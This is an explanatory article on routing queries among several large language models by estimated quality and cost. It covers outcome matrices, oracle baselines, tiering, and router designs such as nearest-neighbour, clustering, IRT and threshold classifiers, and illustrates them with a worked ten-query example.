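# Routing queries among several large language models by estimated quality

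## What is a router for language models, and what is it compared with?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Companies sell many of them, at very different prices and with different strengths. A router is a program that picks which model in a fixed set answers a given query. The user sends the query to a single address, and the router estimates how well each model would answer it and what the answer would cost, then forwards the query to one of them. The obvious alternative is to send every query to one good model, and a router is worth having only if it does better than that.

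### Why use more than one model

The most obvious reason to route queries among models is price. In November 2026 OpenAI released two models together, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for "your hardest projects" and Sol as the one for "everyday work". In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) lists Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Sol costs a quarter as much, at $2 and $10.

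The cost gap on a single answer can be wider, because models write different amounts before they finish. Willison asked both models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At the highest effort setting, which lets a model work longest, Astra's drawing cost 88.71 cents and Sol's cost 13.69 cents. Models with identical list prices can also differ in cost. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 leading models of 2025 on ten sets of test questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same list prices, but the full run cost 416 dollars with GPT-5 and 769 dollars with Gemini. Qwen3-235B, a much cheaper model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered the same questions for 22 dollars.

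Cheap models do better than expensive ones on some tasks, so choosing a model involves more than deciding how much to spend. GPT-5 had the highest average accuracy in those runs, but on SWE-Bench, a set of real software bugs to repair, it solved 15.8% in Li and colleagues' set-up, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 34.6%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen3-235B scored 53.8% at a total cost of 20 cents, while GPT-5 scored 47.9% at a total cost of 57 dollars.

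The biggest model is not always the best choice for a given query. *Fly-Swat or Cannon?* (Šakota, Peyrard and West, 2023) compared four models on 14 datasets, with the most expensive model costing fifty times as much per token as the cheapest. On 33% of the queries, the biggest model and at least one smaller model both succeeded, so paying for the biggest model brought no benefit. On another 11%, the biggest model failed and a smaller one succeeded. Some of those successes were probably lucky guesses, since several of the datasets allow only two or three possible answers.

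### The basic terms

A router chooses from a set of models called its pool. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) describes a router as a function that takes a query and some settings, such as the highest price the user will pay, and returns one model from the pool. The function does not need access to the models' inner workings.

Some systems rank groups of models, called tiers, instead of single models. The system treats the models in a tier as equal in quality and price. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cost the same, so a buyer might put both in a top tier and Sol in the tier below. The two are only approximately equal in quality, since Willison notes that Astra scores a little lower than Fable on various benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

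Systems also differ in when they choose a model. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) uses this distinction to organise the field. A pre-answer router chooses before any model has attempted the query, so it can use only the query and existing information about the models. A cascade tries a cheap model first, checks the answer, and passes the query to a stronger model if the check fails. The cascade has more information because it can examine an attempted answer, but on a hard query the user pays for the failed attempt as well as the good one.

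Both of these normally return one model's answer to one query. An orchestrator instead assigns the parts or stages of one task to different models, so that one model might plan a change to a program and another write the code. *Router-R1* (Zhang, Feng and You, 2025) describes a system that works somewhat like an orchestrator. Its router is itself a language model, which alternates its own reasoning with calls to other models over several rounds and refines its answer as it goes.

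To build or judge any of these systems, researchers need an outcome matrix, a table that records whether each model answered each query correctly and what the answer cost. Anyone can then test a new router on the stored results without running the models again. Hu and colleagues published an outcome matrix with 405,467 entries. Li and colleagues published another with 391,645, which cost 2,772 dollars in fees and took about 1,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips that run these models.

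Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, put the table into symbols. For query *i* and model *m*, let Y(*i*, *m*) be 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let c(*i*, *m*) be the cost. If r(*i*) is the model that the router picks for query *i*, then over N queries

accuracy of the router = (1/N) × Σ Y(*i*, r(*i*)).

Some tasks, such as summarising, are scored by degree rather than as right or wrong. For these tasks, *Large Language Model Routing with Benchmark Datasets* (Shnitzer, Ou and colleagues, 2023) counts an answer as correct when its score passes a threshold.

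### Two aims and a short history

People route queries for two reasons, and Li and colleagues built a separate pool of models for each. One reason is to get higher accuracy from models of similar size and cost. The pool for this holds 20 small models, each with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the only concern is which model will answer the query correctly. Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialised in programming, solved 76.0% of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, while the general-purpose Qwen3-8B solved 54.7%. On the AIME mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 1.7% and Qwen3-8B scored 76.7%. But on LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 27.9% and Qwen3-8B scored 67.7%, so a rule that sent every query labelled "code" to Qwen2.5-Coder would do badly.

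The other aim is to reduce cost by routing among models that differ in ability and price. The pool for this aim holds the 13 leading models, with output prices from 0.54 to 15 dollars per million tokens, and the router has to find the queries that a cheaper model can answer well enough. Many routers let the user set the balance between accuracy and cost. In Lu and colleagues' version, the router picks the model with the highest score, which is (1 − λ) times the model's estimated chance of answering the query correctly, minus λ times its cost on a common scale. Raising λ from 0 to 1 moves the choice from one based only on accuracy to one based only on cost.

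The first routing papers date from 2023. Shnitzer and colleagues reused benchmark results to choose among 18 open models for each new task, and Šakota and colleagues trained a small model to predict which larger ones would succeed, matching their biggest model's performance at 63% lower cost. FrugalGPT, a cascade, came out the same year. Šakota's router and FrugalGPT were meant to save money from the start, though Li and colleagues describe the early studies as mainly about accuracy, which is true of some of them. Routers that chose between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one were prominent in 2024. Hybrid LLM chose by the predicted difficulty of the query, and RouteLLM learned the choice largely from people's preferences between pairs of answers. Hu and colleagues' benchmark, also from 2024, gave the field a shared outcome matrix. From 2025 companies put routers inside their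 own products, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Hugging Face's HuggingChat Omni. By 2026 there were enough methods for large comparisons under common conditions, and Lu and colleagues tested 21.

### A ten-query example

A small invented outcome matrix can show what a router is compared with. The pool has three models, Small, Middle and Large, which cost 1, 4 and 10 cents a query. Queries 1 to 5 are coding problems and 6 to 10 are maths problems.

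| Query | Subject | Small (1 cent) | Middle (4 cents) | Large (10 cents) | Cheapest correct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding | right | right | right | Small |
| 2 | Coding | right | right | right | Small |
| 3 | Coding | wrong | right | right | Middle |
| 4 | Coding | right | wrong | right | Small |
| 5 | Coding | wrong | wrong | right | Large |
| 6 | Maths | right | right | right | Small |
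| 7 | Maths | right | right | right | Small |
| 8 | Maths | wrong | right | right | Middle |
| 9 | Maths | wrong | right | wrong | Middle |
| 10 | Maths | right | wrong | wrong | Small |
| **Correct** | | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| **Total cost** | | 10 cents | 40 cents | 100 cents | 28 cents |

The weakest baseline is choosing a model at random. If each model is equally likely to get each query, the expected number of correct answers is the average of 6, 7 and 8, which is 7 out of 10, or 70%. The expected cost is 5 cents a query, or 50 cents in all. Always using Middle gives the same accuracy for 40 cents, so beating random choice is weak evidence that a router is useful.

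In practice, the most important comparison is with using the best single model for every query. The best single model is the one with the highest average score on the queries in question. Here that is Large, with 8 of 10 for 100 cents. Li and colleagues pick this model after seeing all the scores, which slightly favors the single model over the router, because a real buyer has to choose a model in advance and may choose wrongly.

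In this example, a very simple router can be both more accurate and cheaper than Large. It sends coding problems to Large, which gets all five right for 50 cents, and maths problems to Middle, which gets four of five right for 20 cents. The total is 9 of 10 for 70 cents. If the only aim were to save money, the router could send maths to Small instead, which gets three of five right for 5 cents. The total would then be 8 of 10 for 55 cents, which matches Large's accuracy at little more than half the price.

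At the top stands the oracle, an imaginary router that knows every model's result in advance and picks a correct model whenever one exists. In Lu and colleagues' symbols,

accuracy of the oracle = (1/N) × Σ max Y(*i*, *m*),

where the maximum runs over all models *m* in the pool. A query therefore counts as correct if any model solves it. In the example the oracle sends six queries to Small, three to Middle and one to Large, and gets 10 of 10 for 6 + 12 + 10 = 28 cents.

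That low cost depends on how the oracle chooses when several models are correct. Li and colleagues, like Hu and colleagues, have it choose the cheapest correct model. The formula above covers only accuracy, so it also allows an oracle that always chooses the most expensive correct model, which would spend 85 cents on the same ten right answers. With the cheapest-model rule, the oracle in Hu and colleagues' data behaved much as it does here, seldom choosing GPT-4, then among the strongest and most expensive models, and often choosing two small models that were right only about half the time overall.

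The oracle gap is the difference in accuracy between the oracle and a given policy. It is 20 percentage points for always using Large, and 10 for the rule that splits coding from maths. A router can't be expected to close the gap completely, because the oracle uses results that a real router doesn't have when it decides. The oracle itself usually falls short of 100%, because there are some queries that no model in the pool answers correctly. On one of Lu and colleagues' benchmarks, with nine models, it reached 82.7%. Lucky guesses inflate that figure a little, since any of the nine models might guess the right answer. When Lu and colleagues took ten answers from each model and used the majority answer, the oracle's accuracy fell only to 81.7%, so luck explains little of its lead on that benchmark.

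Oracle figures from different papers do not always measure the same thing. Shnitzer and colleagues' oracle picks the best model for each task and uses it for every query in that task. It averaged 77.3% over 29 datasets, against 68.8% for Llama 2 70B, the best single model. In the ten-query example, such an oracle would choose one model for coding and another for maths, and would score only 9 of 10.

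The last correct answer is harder to get. Queries 9 and 10 are both maths, but only Middle solves one and only Small solves the other, so no rule based on subject can get both right. A router would have to tell them apart by their wording. It could not use the table, which exists only because all three models have already answered. For a new query, a router must rely on estimates from earlier queries.

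## How is each model's quality estimated, and how are models sorted into tiers?

A router estimates each model's quality from a profiling set, a collection of earlier queries with scored answers from some or all of the models in the pool. It can use the scores to calculate one average per model, calculate an average per model in each subject, or predict each model's quality on every new query. Finer estimates capture more of the differences between models, but each is based on less data.

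### From one score per model to one per query

The coarsest estimate of a model's quality is its average accuracy over the whole profiling set. In the ten-query example, this is 60% for Small, 70% for Middle and 80% for Large. These averages identify the best single model, but routing by them can't improve on that model's accuracy, because Large ranks first for every query.

Averages by subject are more useful. Large scores 100% on coding and 60% on maths, while Middle scores 60% and 80%, so a router can send coding queries to Large and maths queries to Middle. Some systems split the scores further. PerfOrch, a coding orchestrator, ranks models by both problem category and stage of work.

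The trouble is that Middle's lead in maths comes down to one answer out of five. A common remedy is to pull each subject score part of the way back towards the model's overall average. Lai, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Should Pay for Itself*, do this in a router called SaveRouter:

adjusted score = (correct answers in the subject + τ × overall average) / (queries in the subject + τ).

The constant τ has the same effect as adding τ imaginary queries on which the model performed at its overall average. With τ = 5, Middle's maths score becomes (4 + 5 × 0.7) / 10 = 0.75 and Large's becomes (3 + 5 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.70, so Middle still leads. With τ = 10, they tie at 0.73.

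SaveRouter uses this formula while it decides which models to try on which profiling queries. Its final estimates start from a baseline that also accounts for the difficulty of each group of queries, then add a correction for the individual query. Lai and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, using Li and colleagues' outcome matrix. Removing the correction for individual queries lowered the full system's best score from 63.4% to 61.8%, and putting all queries in a single group lowered it further, to 59.9%.

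The most fine-grained estimate is a predicted chance of success for each model on each query. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) describes a router built at Microsoft that uses such estimates for agents, systems in which a model calls outside tools. A small network takes the query as input and outputs eight probabilities, one for each model in the pool. Agarwal's team calibrates these probabilities, adjusting them so that a model correctly answers about 70% of the queries on which it is given a 70% chance of success.

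Calibrated estimates can still be useless for routing. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a cheap model that is right 90% of the time and an expensive one that is right 99% of the time. A router that predicts 90% for the cheap model on every query is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't show which queries the cheap model will get wrong. To reach 98% accuracy, it would have to send 89% of queries to the expensive model. Even if that model cost 25 times as much, the router would save only about a tenth of the cost of using it for every query.

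All of these estimates need an outcome matrix, but a partly filled one may be enough and costs less. Lai's team found that two existing routers reached 99% of their usual accuracy, one with only 30% of the entries filled and the other with 60%.

### What counts as a correct answer

The entries in the matrix are labels, and every way of producing them makes mistakes. The simplest way is to compare the model's answer with a stored one. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) did this for four of Google's Gemma 4 models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The grading program could not find an answer letter in 12.4% of the smallest model's responses and 5.4% of the largest's. Most of these responses had been cut off by the limit of 256 tokens per answer, which 65% of MMLU responses reached. A router trained on labels that count responses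 without a letter as wrong would partly learn which models write briefly.

The comparison with stored answers can also be too strict. Agarwal's team tested whether models had called the right tool with the right values. An existing checker passed 35.1% of GPT-5.3-chat's responses on five datasets, while the team's corrected version passed 85.8% of the same responses. The old checker rejected lists whose items were in a different order, and calls that left out an optional value when the default was correct. Some stored answers were also wrong, and the team corrected 27% of the entries in one dataset. The new checker accepts some differently worded phrases as equivalent, so it may sometimes be too lenient.

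Researchers can grade code by running it against a set of tests, so the wording of the answer doesn't matter. But tests try only some possible inputs, and Elbakoury and colleagues point out that a program can pass them all and still be wrong.

Many queries have no single right answer. For these, people can compare two responses and say which they prefer, as they did for RouteLLM. But because a preference is relative, it doesn't show whether the preferred answer, or the cheaper model's answer, was good enough.

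Another language model can replace human raters as a judge at lower cost. Garg and Sagtani compared a judge's marks with the stored answers and found that the judge could be too harsh or too generous. The largest Gemma model chose the right letter on 82.1% of the MMLU questions where a program could read its answer, but the judge gave full marks to only 58.3% of its responses. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the judge gave full marks to 88.8% of its responses, although only 83.3% of the readable answers were right.

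These errors change the apparent value of routing. Replacing the smallest model with the largest raised the MMLU score by 15.9 percentage points according to the judge, but by 28.9 points according to the stored answers. On MedQA, the judge overstated the gain, at 50.7 points instead of 40.4. Garg and Sagtani attribute the errors to the judge rewarding fluent and complete explanations. The length limit probably also accounts for part of the MMLU difference, because a judge will mark down an explanation that stops halfway. The judge was also one of the four models tested, which is a weakness of the study.

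Even accurate labels can mislead a router that keeps only one per query, often the cheapest model that answered correctly. In the ten-query example, that model is Small for six queries, so a program that always picks Small gets 60% of the labels right without reading the queries. Garg and Sagtani trained three routers on labels of which 79.3% named the smallest model, and all three learned to choose it almost every time. A router trained on randomly shuffled labels did equally well by this measure. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, avoid the problem by keeping a separate right-or-wrong label for each model. The router then learns that all three models solve query 1, rather than that Small is the only right choice.

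Any of these labels can also flatter a model that saw the questions in training.

### Item response theory

A score of 80% means more on a hard exam than on an easy one. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together, from one table of right and wrong answers. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IRT-Router*, applied it to routing, with models as the candidates and queries as the questions. With a single ability score per model, the formula is

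chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(aθ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the query's difficulty, and a is the query's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If a query has a = 2 and b = 1, then for a model with ability 1.5, aθ − b = 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−2), or 88%. For a model with ability 0.5, aθ − b = 0, and the chance is 50%.

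If each model has only one ability score and a is positive, the abler model has the better predicted chance on every query, so the formula could never predict that Middle beats Large on maths. Song and colleagues therefore give each model 25 ability scores and each query 25 discriminations, and replace aθ with the sum of the 25 products of each ability score and its matching discrimination.

An example with two ability scores per model shows the effect. Suppose Middle has an ability of 1.5 in maths and 0.5 in coding, while Large has 0.5 in maths and 2 in coding. If a maths query has a discrimination of 2 for maths and 0 for coding, and a difficulty of 1, Middle's chance is 88% and Large's is 50%. For a coding query with the discriminations swapped and the same difficulty, Large's chance is 95% and Middle's is 50%.

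No model has answered a new query yet, so the router must estimate the query's difficulty from its text. IRT-Router first turns the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Learned weights then convert the embedding into a difficulty and 25 discriminations. IRT-Router derives each model's abilities in the same way from a short written profile of the model. Training adjusts the weights until the predicted chances fit the outcome matrix.

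On test queries from eight datasets, the simpler of Song's two versions chose among 20 models and scored 80.7% for 42 cents, while GPT-4o scored 77.5% for $12.93. But DeepSeek-Chat was a better single model than GPT-4o. It averaged 81% on the training queries, which came from the same datasets, and cost 28 cents per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-4o. Using DeepSeek-Chat for every query would probably have matched the router. The router sent 80% of the hardest queries to DeepSeek-Chat and 99% of the easiest to an even cheaper Qwen model.

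The router also rarely picked the model with the best balance of accuracy and cost for a query. It did so 2.7% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from choosing randomly among 20 models. Song and colleagues attribute this partly to several models in the pool performing almost identically. Accuracy stayed high because many models can usually answer a given query.

### One sampled answer or several

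Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a query correctly once and wrongly the next time. Most outcome matrices record only one attempt. Elbakoury and colleagues work through what can go wrong. Suppose a small model succeeds on a query 60% of the time and a middle one 90% of the time, and the target is 85%. Only the middle model is good enough. If each model answers once, there are four possible results:

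| Result of one trial | Probability | Cheapest correct model |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% | Small model |
| Only the small model succeeds | 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% | Small model |
| Only the middle model succeeds | 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% | Middle model |
| Both fail | 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% | None |

The trial marks the small model as adequate in 60% of cases, although the model never meets the target. With 20 attempts, this error would shrink, as the small model would reach 85% by luck less than 2% of the time. The middle model would reach 85% about 87% of the time, so a model that qualifies would still sometimes fail.

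Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, measured how much this matters in practice. They took 200 queries from each of three benchmarks, had GPT-4o reword every query in five ways, and ran six models five times on each version, which gave 25 answers per model per query. The apparent best model changed between samples for 97% of queries on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and for 64.5% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. These figures include changes between nearly equal models, so they overstate the practical damage.

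Their method, DARS, replaces the single label with a summary of the repeated answers:

value of a model = average quality − λ × average cost − β × spread of the quality scores.

The last term penalises unreliable models. The default β is 0.2. The spread is the standard deviation, which is 0.49 for a model that succeeds 60% of the time and 0.30 for one that succeeds 90%. Ignoring cost, the two models in the table above would get values of 0.50 and 0.84.

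Lai and colleagues trained seven types of router on both kinds of label and tested each in six settings. DARS gave the better result in 40 of the 42 comparisons. The average gain was a little under 0.02 on a scale where 1 means always right at no cost, and the largest was 0.06. They tested the parts of the method separately on only one router. Its score rose from 0.612 to 0.626 with averaging alone and to 0.648 with the penalty for spread, so more than half of the gain came from the penalty. Three rewordings with three answers each worked nearly as well as the full 25. Some of the benefit may come from having more data, because the other routers learned from a single answer per model and query.

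Agarwal and colleagues found much less need for repetition. They ran their models 20 times on tool-calling queries, and each model had the same outcome every time on 78% to 90% of them. Training on success rates instead of single results brought no clear gain. Tool calls are short and leave less room for variation than long reasoning does. The team also had about 78,000 training queries, enough for many random errors to average out, while DARS had 200 per benchmark. Repeated answers are probably worth collecting when the profiling set is small and the tasks need long reasoning.

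### Drawing the tiers

Tiers simplify routing because the router only has to decide how strong a model the query needs. Tiers are usually based on price. Elbakoury and colleagues use hypothetical prices of $30 per million output tokens for the top tier, $12 for the middle tier and $1.20 for the small tier.

Models often rank differently by price than by quality, as DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o did. In the ten-query example, Small beats Large on query 10, and Middle beats Large on maths as a whole at less than half the price. A router that treats Large as the safe choice for hard queries would fail query 9 by sending it to Large instead of Middle, which solves it.

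A better method is to compare cost and quality within each subject and drop any model that costs more than another without scoring higher. In the example, this removes Middle from coding, where it costs four times as much as Small and both get three of five right. It also removes Large from maths, where it scores the same as Small. That leaves Small and Large as the tiers for coding, and Small and Middle for maths.

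Garg and Sagtani found a similar case among the Gemma models. Two had median response times of 2.7 and 2.8 seconds, but the judge gave full marks to 54.0% of one model's responses and 63.3% of the other's. The better one has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion at a time, so it runs about as fast as the weaker one, which has 4 billion in total. If the tiers are based on speed and quality, there is no reason to include the weaker model.

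Models with the same average score may still belong in different tiers. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63.2% in the same tests, almost the same as the 26-billion-parameter Gemma. But Llama scored 11 points higher on MMLU, while Gemma scored 98.2% to Llama's 67.7% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Gemma also judged the answers, so the exact sizes of these gaps are doubtful, but a coding router should not treat the two models as equals.

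Cost needs measuring too, since a model with a low list price may write long answers. On HumanEval, the smallest Gemma model wrote 1.65 times as many tokens as the largest. Switchcraft therefore ranks models by their average actual cost on the profiling queries. Agarwal and colleagues found that some models with lower list prices cost more in practice, and that the more expensive models were not consistently better at calling tools.

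Small differences in score shouldn't decide a model's tier. A score of 80% on 300 queries has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so a model at 78% and one at 81% may be equally good.

### Choosing the pool

The pool of models limits how well a router can perform, and adding models helps less as the pool grows. Li and colleagues found that the oracle's accuracy rose most between a very small pool and a moderate one, and little after that. The choice of models mattered more than the number. Small pools of the models with the highest average accuracy consistently beat random pools of the same size, and a well-chosen small pool could beat a larger random one.

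The gains shrink because the oracle needs only one model that can solve each query. In the ten-query example, Large fails on queries 9 and 10. Middle solves query 9 and Small solves query 10, so with all three models the oracle gets every query right, and no further model can raise its accuracy. A second model that solved exactly the same queries as Large would have added nothing, despite having a higher average than Middle or Small.

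Shihab and colleagues turn this into a procedure that starts with one main model and repeatedly adds the model that solves the most queries the pool still gets wrong. They prove that the added models solve at least 63% as many of the main model's failed queries as the best possible set of the same size. This guarantee applies to the oracle, and a real router may not be able to tell which of the added models to use. Shihab and colleagues also warn against choosing the pool and testing the router on the same queries, since models that got lucky on those queries are more likely to enter the pool.

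Adding a model from a different family may solve more of the remaining queries than adding another size from the same family. Garg and Sagtani gave DeepSeek-Chat a sample of the queries that no Gemma model had solved, and it solved 46.7% of those from MMLU and 36.2% of those from MedQA. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the judge had scored some of Gemma's correct MMLU answers too low.

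A router can only affect accuracy on queries that some models get right and others get wrong, so a quick test of a pool is how often its models disagree in this way. *LLM Router* (2026) reports disagreement on 86.0% of queries for a pool of small models, 61.5% for a pool of leading models, and 34.7% for a mixed pool. The mixed pool's rate was low largely because every model was right on 52.5% of the queries, where a router can only lower the price. The pools were tested on different sets of queries, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

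## How does a router choose before any model has answered?

A pre-answer router estimates each model's chance of answering the query correctly, then weighs those chances against what the answers would cost. The weighing is usually a one-line formula, so routers differ mostly in how they estimate the chances.

### Weighing quality against cost

Let p be a model's estimated chance of success and c its cost, scaled so that the most expensive model in the pool costs 1. The router picks the model with the highest utility:

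utility = (1 − λ)p − λc.

Here λ is the weight on cost, from 0 to 1. In the ten-query example, the overall averages give p = 0.6 for Small, 0.7 for Middle and 0.8 for Large. Their costs of 1, 4 and 10 cents become c = 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0.

| λ | Small | Middle | Large | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Large |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 | Middle |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.10 | Small |

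Large wins until λ reaches about 0.14, and Small wins above 0.25.

The rule becomes useful when p varies from query to query. If p is each model's accuracy in the query's subject, then at λ = 0.2 coding queries go to Large, with a utility of 0.60, and maths queries go to Middle, with 0.56. This split got 9 of 10 right for 70 cents. At λ = 0.35, coding queries move to Small and maths queries stay with Middle. The router then gets 7 right for 25 cents. Always using Middle also gets 7 right but costs 40 cents.

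The effect of a given λ depends on how the system scales cost. If a fourth model joins the pool at 20 cents a query, every other model's c halves. At λ = 0.2, the averages then favour Large over Middle, by 0.54 to 0.52, although neither model has changed. *LLM Router* instead uses λ as the weight on accuracy, so raising it makes the router spend more.

The router also has to estimate cost, because nobody knows how long an answer will be until a model has written it. *LLM Router* uses each model's median answer length on the training queries. CARROT, another router, predicts a separate length for every query.

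Some routers skip these estimates and train a classifier to name the best model directly. Yang Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, compares the two approaches and recommends estimating quality and cost separately. The best model for a query depends on λ, so a classifier trained to name it is tied to one balance of quality and cost. Separate estimates let the operator change λ without retraining. Li also warns that a direct classifier can score well just by choosing expensive models.

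### Nearest neighbours

The simplest way to estimate p for a new query is to look up similar queries in the profiling set. The router turns every profiling query into an embedding, as IRT-Router does, and stores it with the models' results. When a new query arrives, the router embeds it, finds the k closest stored queries, and averages each model's recorded scores and costs on them. It then applies the utility rule.

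Suppose a new maths query arrives in the ten-query example and its three nearest neighbours are queries 7, 8 and 9. Small solved one of them, Middle solved all three and Large solved two, so their estimated quality scores are 0.33, 1.0 and 0.67. At λ = 0.2, the router chooses Middle by a wide margin.

The choice of k matters. With k = 1 and query 10 as the nearest neighbour, the router would pick Small because of a single answer. With k = 10, it would use the whole table and so compare the models by their overall averages. Some versions give closer neighbours more weight, which makes the exact value of k less important.

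Yang Li tested a well-tuned nearest-neighbour router against linear models, neural networks and routers that represent queries and models as a graph, using results from three public leaderboards. It matched the more complex methods and often beat them. Lu and colleagues also found that most methods reach nearly the same accuracy. Li's explanation is that queries with similar embeddings tend to suit the same models, so more complex methods add little once a router has enough stored examples.

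The method needs no training, but it has to search the stored queries for each new query. For services with heavy traffic, Moslem and Kelleher describe a system called PORT that uses a faster, approximate search and keeps each model within a token budget.

### Clusters of similar queries

A router can also group the profiling queries in advance and store one score per model for each group. Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a router, Avengers-Pro, in *Beyond GPT-5*. They took 2,603 queries from six benchmarks, used 70% for profiling and kept the rest for testing. An embedding model turned each query into 4,096 numbers, and a standard algorithm sorted the profiling queries into 60 clusters, averaging about 30 queries each.

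For each cluster, Avengers-Pro records every model's accuracy and total cost, and rescales both so that the lowest value among the models is 0 and the highest is 1. Each model's score in the cluster is then

score = α × scaled accuracy + (1 − α) × (1 − scaled cost).

This ranks models as the utility rule does with λ = 1 − α, except that it uses scaled accuracy instead of p. The scaling gives the best model in a cluster 1 and the worst 0, whether their scores run from 80% to 82% or from 20% to 90%. When the range is narrow, the router may therefore pay a lot for a tiny improvement.

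For a new query, the router finds the four nearest clusters, adds up each model's scores in them, and picks the model with the highest total. Using four clusters instead of one makes the choice less sensitive to where the cluster boundaries fall.

Zhang and colleagues compared the router with each of the eight models in its pool. GPT-5-medium, the best single model, averaged 62.3% accuracy for $47.96. With all the weight on accuracy, the router averaged 66.7% for $47.13. With α = 0.53, it matched GPT-5-medium's accuracy for $35.05, which is 27% less.

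Most of the 4.4-point gain came from two benchmarks. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, the router scored 59.7% and GPT-5-medium scored 44.4%. On SimpleQA, the scores were 56.4% and 47.6%. The gain on LiveCodeBench was only about one point, and the router did slightly worse on τ²-bench, which tests agents. The comparison is also flawed because the router and the single models apparently did not answer the same GPQA questions. The router was tested on the held-out 30%, while the single models' scores match fractions of all 198 questions.

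With all the weight on cost, the router scored 0% on τ²-bench. The benchmark's tasks require tool calls, and GPT-5-chat is the only model in the pool that can't make them. The router probably sent every task to GPT-5-chat because it looked cheapest. A minimum quality requirement would prevent this.

Choosing the number of clusters involves the same compromise as choosing k. In *The Avengers* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the system, accuracy on test queries was stable between about 14 and 140 clusters. With fewer, the clusters mixed queries that suited different models. With more, nearly every profiling query had its own cluster, so accuracy on those queries approached the oracle's, but accuracy on test queries fell sharply.

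Adding a model to Avengers-Pro means running it on the profiling queries and recording its scores. UniRoute represents a new model by its errors on a small set of queries. Bandit routers adapt to a changing pool of models by learning from feedback while in use.

### Classifiers and thresholds

When the pool has only a weak, cheap model and a strong, expensive one, as in many routers from 2024, the utility rule reduces to a threshold. The router should pick the strong model when

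p(strong) − p(weak) > λ / (1 − λ) × (c(strong) − c(weak)).

For Small and Large at λ = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. Large leads by 0.4 in coding, which is more than 0.225, so it gets the coding queries. The two are level in maths, so Small gets the maths queries. If the costs stay about the same from query to query, the router only has to predict the strong model's lead.

In *Hybrid LLM*, Ding, Mallick and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to predict the chance that the weak model's answer is at least as good as the strong model's. Queries that score above a threshold go to the weak model. They call these queries "easy", but some may score high because both models fail them equally badly.

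Ding and colleagues tried three kinds of training label. The first compares one answer from each model and records whether the weak model's is at least as good. The second takes ten answers from each and records how often the weak model does at least as well. Both work poorly when the strong model is far better, because nearly all the labels are then zero. With one such pair, almost 90% of queries had a label of zero. The third therefore also counts the weak model's answer as good enough if it is worse by no more than a margin t. They choose the t that spreads the labels out most, so that the classifier has differences to learn from.

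Their main result is up to 40% fewer calls to the large model with no loss of quality, as measured by BART score, an automatic rating of text. The result depends on which models are paired. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that sending 40% of queries to the smaller model caused no drop in quality with Llama 2 7B and 13B, but a 2.9% drop with Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5-turbo. In the second pair, Llama matched or beat GPT-3.5-turbo on only about 20% of queries, so the 40% sent to it had to include some that it answered worse. The two Llama models are close enough in quality that even a poor router would probably lose little.

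RouteLLM (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) predicts the chance that people would prefer the strong model's answer to the weak model's, and sends the query to the strong model if that chance is at or above a threshold. The main training data was about 65,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The data covered 64 models, so each pair had less than 0.1% of the votes on average. Ong and colleagues therefore sorted the models into ten tiers by their Arena scores and treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak.

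They tried four predictors. One of the best was matrix factorisation, a technique from systems that recommend films or products. It learns a short list of numbers for each model and converts each query's embedding into a list of the same length. To score a model on a query, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and takes a weighted sum of the products. The chance that the strong model wins is then

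1 / (1 + e^−(strong model's score − weak model's score)).

Suppose the strong model's list is (2, 1), the weak model's is (1, 1), and all the weights are 1. For a query with the list (1, 0), the strong model scores 2 and the weak model scores 1, so the strong model's chance is 73%. For a query with the list (0, 1), both models score 1, and the chance is 50%. With a threshold of 60%, only the first query goes to the strong model. IRT-Router uses a similar calculation but learns from right and wrong answers instead of preferences.

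Ong and colleagues tested the routers with GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. They measured what share of queries had to go to GPT-4 to close half the quality gap between the two. Random routing needs about 50%. On MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions, matrix factorisation needed 25.3% when trained on Arena votes alone. Adding about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost around $700 to label, reduced this to 13.4%.

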